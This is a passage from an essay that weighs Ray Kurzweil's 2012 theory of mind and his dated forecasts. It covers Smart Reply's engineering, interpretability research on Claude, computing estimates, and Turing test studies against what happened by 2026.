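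The researchers then tested successive versions on users. They measured how often people clicked a suggestion, and how long the system took, relative to the LSTM version:

| Version | Click rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network makes a shortlist, slower one ranks it | 67% | 10% |
| Adds a preference for common replies | 88% | 10% |
| Adds better data sampling and the two-level structure | 104% | 10% |
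| Drops the slower network | 104% | 2% |
| Adds a faster search | 104% | 1% |

The preference for common replies corrected a side effect of training. Common replies had often been used as examples of wrong answers to other emails, so the system had learned to avoid them. For the email "Did you manage to print the document?", it suggested "It's printed." before the correction and "Yes, I did." after it.

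The final system was an engineering success, with slightly more clicks at a hundredth of the delay, but it is weaker evidence for the hierarchy. The two-level structure was introduced together with better data sampling, so these results can't show how much each contributed to the rise from 88% to 104%. Much of the speed came from calculating the replies in advance and searching them efficiently. The hierarchy also had only two levels, which engineers laid out by hand, so it was very different from one that builds itself.

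In *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, Strope and Kurzweil (2017) nonetheless presented hierarchy as the new idea and said that the way humans understand language had inspired it. They pointed out that language itself is hierarchical, from letters and words up to books and libraries.

The transformer paper appeared about six weeks after the Smart Reply paper. Both groups wanted to avoid the LSTM's slow word-by-word processing. Kurzweil's colleagues added the n-grams together, while the transformer keeps every word separate and learns which ones to combine. That made the transformer far better suited to writing. Smart Reply could only choose from existing sentences, and Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed generating new ones.

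Google's next email feature, which Wu (2018) described in *Smart Compose*, finished a sentence as the user typed. It averaged the words of the subject line and previous email, much as Smart Reply had summed its n-grams, but it predicted each next word with a recurrent network, which processes text in order. Wu named the transformer among the designs the team hoped to adopt once they were fast enough. Kurzweil's own group had already begun to use it. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018), on which he is again the last author, offered a version that averaged words and needed less computation, and a more accurate one built on the transformer.

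### Had such machines already failed?

Marcus wanted Kurzweil to prove his theory with a working program. In his 2012 review, he objected that people had already built a series of machines along similar lines, which had often performed poorly.

He had a point about the designs closest to Kurzweil's. Hierarchical temporal memory never became a leading method in vision or language. The best counterexample came from Dileep George, who had worked on that method with Hawkins, and his colleagues. *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency and breaks text-based CAPTCHAs* (2017) describes their hierarchical probability model with top-down signals. The model solved two-thirds of the distorted-letter puzzles that the reCAPTCHA service used to keep out bots, and it needed far fewer training examples than deep networks. Kurzweil's APPLE example is also about reading distorted letters,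 so this result counts in favor of that part of his theory. But nobody has turned this kind of model into a general system for language.

Marcus had also likened the theory to Fukushima's neocognitron, but this objection looks much weaker. AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest weeks before his review appeared, was a convolutional network, a design that descends from the neocognitron. It kept the same basic arrangement of feature detectors in layers and added training by gradient descent, more than a million labelled photographs, and much faster chips. The poor record of earlier machines was therefore not good evidence against layered pattern recognition. AlexNet's success doesn't vindicate Kurzweil's design either, because it depended on a training method he had not recommended.

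### Do language models contain recognizers?

Another reason Kurzweil gave in the MIT lecture for preferring a hierarchy of modules was that people could look inside them to see what the system was doing. Nobody builds such modules into a language model, but researchers have found something a little like them.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps the model Claude 3.5 Haiku took to reach its answers. The researchers trained a second network to break the model's activity down into features, each corresponding to a recognizable idea. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". These features respond to a pattern and contribute to further patterns,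 as Kurzweil's recognizers do. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Such features make a language model look a little like a collection of pattern detectors, but a feature can be spread over many neurons, whereas Kurzweil's recognizer is a fixed module of about 100. Features also lack the stored parameters he gave his recognizers. Training produced the features from random weights, which supports his belief that a system can build its own detectors from experience. It also suggests that engineers did not need to supply the elaborate recognizer he designed.

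### Did Kurzweil change his mind?

In 2013 Kurzweil described deep learning as hierarchical learning, which brought it close to his own theory. By the time of the MIT lecture he was saying that deep learning lacked hierarchy, and that connectionist systems (networks that learn from data) should not be just "one big massive neural net". He still thought the neocortex used something like a hidden Markov model and that the brain had no backpropagation. His team used deep learning in each module anyway because, as he put it, "we can use backpropagation, we might as well use it".

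In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives neural networks much more credit. He divides AI into a symbolic school, which writes rules, and a connectionist school, which uses neural networks, and attributes recent rapid progress to networks with many layers. He recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964 to see the Perceptron, a one-layer network that read printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would solve the problem, but had not tried it. Kurzweil blames the long delay before many-layered networks succeeded on expensive computing and on *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what one-layer networks could do. His outline for building a neural network still lists an evolutionary algorithm as one way to choose the wiring and initial weights.

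All this can be read as consistent if connectionism simply means learning instead of programming. In that sense, Kurzweil had been a connectionist for decades. His speech systems learned from recordings, hidden Markov models also learn from data, and the 2012 book preferred self-organizing methods to hand-written rules for language.

But he did change his mind about how machines should learn. In 2012, many researchers already agreed that machines should learn from data but disagreed about the method. Kurzweil chose hidden Markov models and genetic algorithms over neural networks, and his own team later chose neural networks instead. His 2024 account obscures this change because it divides the history of AI into only two schools, symbolic and connectionist, with no obvious place for the statistical methods on which he built his speech business.

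## Which of the book's forecasts came true?

Kurzweil changed his preferred method between 2012 and 2024 but kept his predicted dates. In the 2024 sequel, he still expected human-level AI by the end of the decade and wrote that "we have kept on schedule". He tends to grade himself generously. He counted 86% of his 1999 predictions for 2009 as right or nearly right, while outside assessors put the share below half.

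His dated forecasts from 2012 come from the book and from an interview he conducted with himself to promote it. As of December 2026 they stand as follows:

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Verdict | Room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Question-answering systems that really work" | 2015–17 | Assistants handled simple facts; ChatGPT came in 2022 | About five years late | Large |
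| Search based on "actual understanding" of pages | 2015–17 | Google added the language model BERT in 2019 | About two years late | Large |
| Systems that listen in and answer before anyone asks | 2015–17 | Unprompted help from email and calendars, not from overheard speech | Half right | Moderate |
| Widespread public use of driverless cars | Late 2010s | A small service near Phoenix | Wrong | Moderate |
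| Personal computers routinely reach 10¹⁴ cps | Well before 2020 | A few costly graphics cards did, at low precision | Wrong | Moderate |
| 10¹⁶ cps for $1,000 | Early 2020s | At most about 4 × 10¹⁴ | Wrong | Small |
| A supercomputer reaches 10¹⁹ cps | Early 2020s | 10¹⁸ at high precision, over 10¹⁹ at low precision | Roughly right | Large |
| New technology displaces flat silicon chips | About 2020 | Flat chips remained standard, with more stacking | Wrong | Moderate |
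| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | A model passed a five-minute version in 2025 | Early, on a short test | Large |
| AI matches people wherever they were still ahead | 2029 | Ahead in much intellectual work, behind in some tasks | Open | Large |
| People accept convincing machines as conscious | From 2029 | Some users do | Open | Very large |
| A simulation of a whole human brain (Markram's forecast) | 2023 | Nobody built one | Wrong | Small |

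### The next three to five years

In the interview, Kurzweil listed what people would see within three to five years, or between the end of 2015 and the end of 2017. By then Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant could give the height of a mountain or tomorrow's weather. Finding answers in ordinary prose was much harder. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen et al., 2017) describes a system that searched the whole encyclopedia and gave the exact answer less than a third of the time. The public first got a system that could attempt almost any question when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT also made up facts, so someone who interprets "really work" strictly would choose a later date.

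Kurzweil's own job at Google was to improve search, and in 2014 he was still describing better search as a goal. Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil's Job At Google* quotes him saying that articles contain a message and that computers "are not picking up on that". By then, Google could handle a simple follow-up, such as "How tall is he?" after a question about Barack Obama's age. Kurzweil also said that Watson did "a sort of pattern matching" and didn't understand that when John sells Mary his red Volvo, ownership changes hands. Two years earlier, he had defended Watson against critics with a similar complaint.

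The clearest change came in October 2019, when Google began using BERT, a transformer language model, in its search engine. Google gave the example of a query about whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needs a visa. The old system had missed the importance of "to" and returned a page for Americans visiting Brazil. Google expected BERT to affect about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. BERT mostly helped with interpreting queries and short passages, so calling the forecast "two years late" is fairly generous.

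The third forecast, about systems that anticipate people's needs, had partly come true before Kurzweil made it. Google Now, released in July 2012, warned users about traffic before they set off. In 2015, Smart Reply began suggesting replies to emails. But Kurzweil also expected machines to listen in on spoken conversations, and the smart speakers of 2017 responded only after a wake word. Privacy concerns were probably as big an obstacle as the technology.

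Kurzweil wrote that widespread use of driverless cars around the world was "not expected until late in this decade". Read literally, he gave only an earliest date and reported what others expected. Most readers would take the sentence as a forecast, however, and as a forecast it failed. At the end of 2019 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, ran a limited service in the Phoenix suburbs. It opened fully driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020.

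### How much computing does a brain need?

The 2029 date depends partly on an estimate of the brain's processing speed. *How to Create a Mind* assumes that imitating one recognizer for one cycle takes about 3,000 calculations, a figure based on Kurzweil's experience with hierarchical hidden Markov models. The brain runs at about 100 cycles per second, so:

300 million recognizers × 3,000 calculations × 100 cycles per second = 9 × 10¹³ cps

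Kurzweil rounds this to 10¹⁴. For memory, he assumes that each recognizer has eight inputs and eight downward connections. The address of another recognizer takes about 4 bytes, so the 16 connections need 64 bytes. A one-byte weight for each input brings the total to 72 bytes per recognizer. The 300 million recognizers therefore need 21.6 billion bytes, or roughly 20 billion.

Kurzweil's arithmetic is correct, but his memory estimate allows space for only one of the three parameters that a recognizer stores for each input in his theory. Storing the other two, at one byte each, would raise the total to about 26 billion bytes. Using the neuron count from Azevedo and colleagues, however, would nearly halve both the memory and speed estimates. Neither correction matters much, since Kurzweil wanted only the order of magnitude.

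A much bigger uncertainty is how closely software has to imitate the brain's cells. Kurzweil notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec also estimated 10¹⁴ cps, by scaling up from the retina. But both men assumed that a few hundred thousand calculations per second could reproduce what a whole group of neurons does. In his article for Edge, Moravec acknowledged that representing every neuron could take far more.

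Counting synapses gives higher figures. Merkle's *Brain limits* multiplies 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second. Kurzweil's earlier essay, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶. The book itself gives 10¹⁹ cps for a simulation detailed enough to copy a particular person's brain. The lowest estimate therefore depends on something like Kurzweil's modules being real, or at least a good approximation, and the evidence for them is poor.

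### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Kurzweil wrote that a routine desktop in 2012 could perform 10¹⁰ calculations per second (cps) and that personal computers would routinely reach 10¹⁴ "well before the end of this decade". An ordinary desktop processor in 2019 performed fewer than 10¹². Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2018, reached roughly 10¹⁴ on the low-precision multiplications that neural networks use, but only 1.3 × 10¹³ in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's top consumer card did not pass 10¹⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic until January 2025, at a price of $1,999. By 2020, a few enthusiasts had the computing power Kurzweil described, but it was not routine.

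He missed by more with his forecast of 10¹⁶ cps for $1,000 by the early 2020s. The RTX 4090 of 2022 cost $1,599 and provided, per $1,000, about 5 × 10¹³ cps in 32-bit arithmetic or 4 × 10¹⁴ in 8-bit. Even the 8-bit figure is only about 1/25 of what he forecast.

The forecast also required much faster growth than Kurzweil's own trend. Going from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶ cps in ten years means doubling every six months. In the sequel, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is a doubling roughly every 16 months. Even starting from a good 2012 graphics card instead of an ordinary desktop, $1,000 would have bought only about 10¹⁵ cps in 2022 at that pace.

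His supercomputer forecast was more accurate. Frontier, the fastest machine in the 2022 rankings, reached 1.1 × 10¹⁸ cps in 64-bit arithmetic, about a tenth of what he predicted. By 2024 companies had built AI clusters that exceeded 10¹⁹ cps at lower precision. Language models run mostly in such data centres, so slow progress in home computers did little to delay them. Companies made up for the higher price of computing by spending far more on it.

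### A childhood of computing

The book's estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the brain also allows a rough comparison between educating a person and training a model. Over 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, a brain would perform about 6 × 10²² calculations at that rate. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, about five times as many. Recent large models have taken 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, or roughly 160 to 1,600 times as many as the brain.

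If Kurzweil's estimate is right, computing power was no longer the main obstacle by 2020, and today's training gets much less out of each operation than a brain does. But the comparison can't confirm the estimate. With Merkle's figure of 10¹⁶ operations per second, the same 20 years come to 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and training the largest models took only about 16 times as many. The two kinds of learning also differ, since a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a language model starts from random weights and reads far more text than anyone could in 20 years.

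Running a trained model takes much less computation than training it. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each word needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per word. Even at 100 words per second, it would need 2 × 10¹³ calculations per second, less than the book's figure for a brain.

### Has a machine passed the Turing test?

In 2012 Kurzweil said that some programs had come close to passing the Turing test, and the book suggests that a version of Watson designed for the test would probably do the same. But *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test for chatbots, never awarded its grand prize and ended in 2020. The paper also describes a large online game from 2023 in which players chatted briefly with a person or a language model. Players talking to a model recognized it 60% of the time.

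Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, later ran their own controlled tests. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute conversations, compared with 67% for real people.

Their next study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), used a harder version. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the machine half the time. Across 284 students and online workers, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of person. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 was picked 56% of the time with the same instructions, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

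Without the study's persona, a young, introverted person who used slang, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time. Kurzweil had predicted that a machine would need a fictional life story and would have to "dumb itself down considerably", because displaying Watson's knowledge would reveal that it was a machine.

On this short test, Kurzweil's forecast came true four years early. But in 2002 he had agreed to much stricter terms in a $20,000 bet on the Long Bets website with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who bet that no computer would pass by 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of at least two volunteers.

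A judge with two hours can look for contradictions in a candidate's life story, or teach the candidate a new game and see how quickly it learns. A model could also fail by learning the game better than a person would. The five-minute results make a win for Kurzweil look likely, but they don't settle the bet.

### Can AI match people in every respect?

Kurzweil treated the Turing test as a sufficient measure of human-level intelligence, but the results since 2025 suggest that it isn't. GPT-4.5 passed the short version while still much worse than people at long, complicated tasks. In his interview with himself, Kurzweil made the stronger claim that by 2029 AI would match human intelligence in every way in which humans were then superior.

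Progress towards this has been fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the testing organization METR reported that public models could complete half of its tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. On coding and optimization, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. The remaining gaps are uneven. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize.

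Kurzweil expected emotional skills to be the last that machines would match. He told O'Keefe that computers were already better than humans at logical thinking, but that humans kept their edge in being funny, being sexy and expressing love. Language models instead became good at imitating warmth well before they were reliable at logic. Physical skill has also lagged. The book describes tying shoelaces as something machines were "only now starting to master", and Google DeepMind showed a robot doing it in 2024.

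Language models can easily describe the themes of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Watson could not do, but their training data includes critics' writing about the novel. An unpublished novel is a fairer test, and current models can write a competent analysis of one.

Most experts expected all this to take longer. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by about 2061.

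The forecasting site Metaculus opened in 2015, so it has no estimate from 2012, when the book came out. In 2020 its users expected general AI to be decades away, but by the end of 2024 their median forecast was around 2031. Kurzweil's date of 2029 now looks better than the experts' medians, though the surveys asked about different milestones and he gave no probability. If AI does every intellectual job by 2029 but still can't do manual work such as plumbing, the verdict on his forecast will depend on whether "human intelligence" includes manual skill.

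### Conscious machines and simulated brains

Kurzweil's line "this will first take place in 2029" refers to machines whose emotional reactions are completely convincing. A 2014 Fourmilab review quoted it instead as a date for human-level intelligence. Kurzweil predicted that people would come to accept such emotionally convincing machines as conscious persons. He also believed that they really would be conscious, but called this a "leap of faith", which no experiment could settle.

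Surveys can at least measure acceptance. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, found that two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience, which falls far short of accepting it as a person. According to a Cato Institute review, Kurzweil argues in the sequel that if an AI proclaims its own consciousness, people have no ethical basis for insisting that only biological beings are conscious. Proclaiming consciousness is a weak standard for language models, which learn from human descriptions of experience and can make such a claim on request.

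The book's forecast of a simulated brain came from Henry Markram, whose work Kurzweil had used as evidence for his modules. Kurzweil reports that Markram aimed to simulate a whole rat brain by 2014 and a human brain by 2023. A summary printed with Markram (2012), a Scientific American article, suggested that a digital whole brain might be possible by 2020. In 2015 Markram's team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, far short of the 100 million he had planned for 2014. The Human Brain Project, a European programme Markram helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and did not produce a model of the entire brain (Shortform, *Ray Kurzweil on Artificial Intelligence and the Human Brain*).

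Kurzweil was more cautious about this route to AI. A simulated brain would still have to be taught, or be given a copy of a real brain's contents, and he did not expect the scanning technology for such a copy until around the 2040s.
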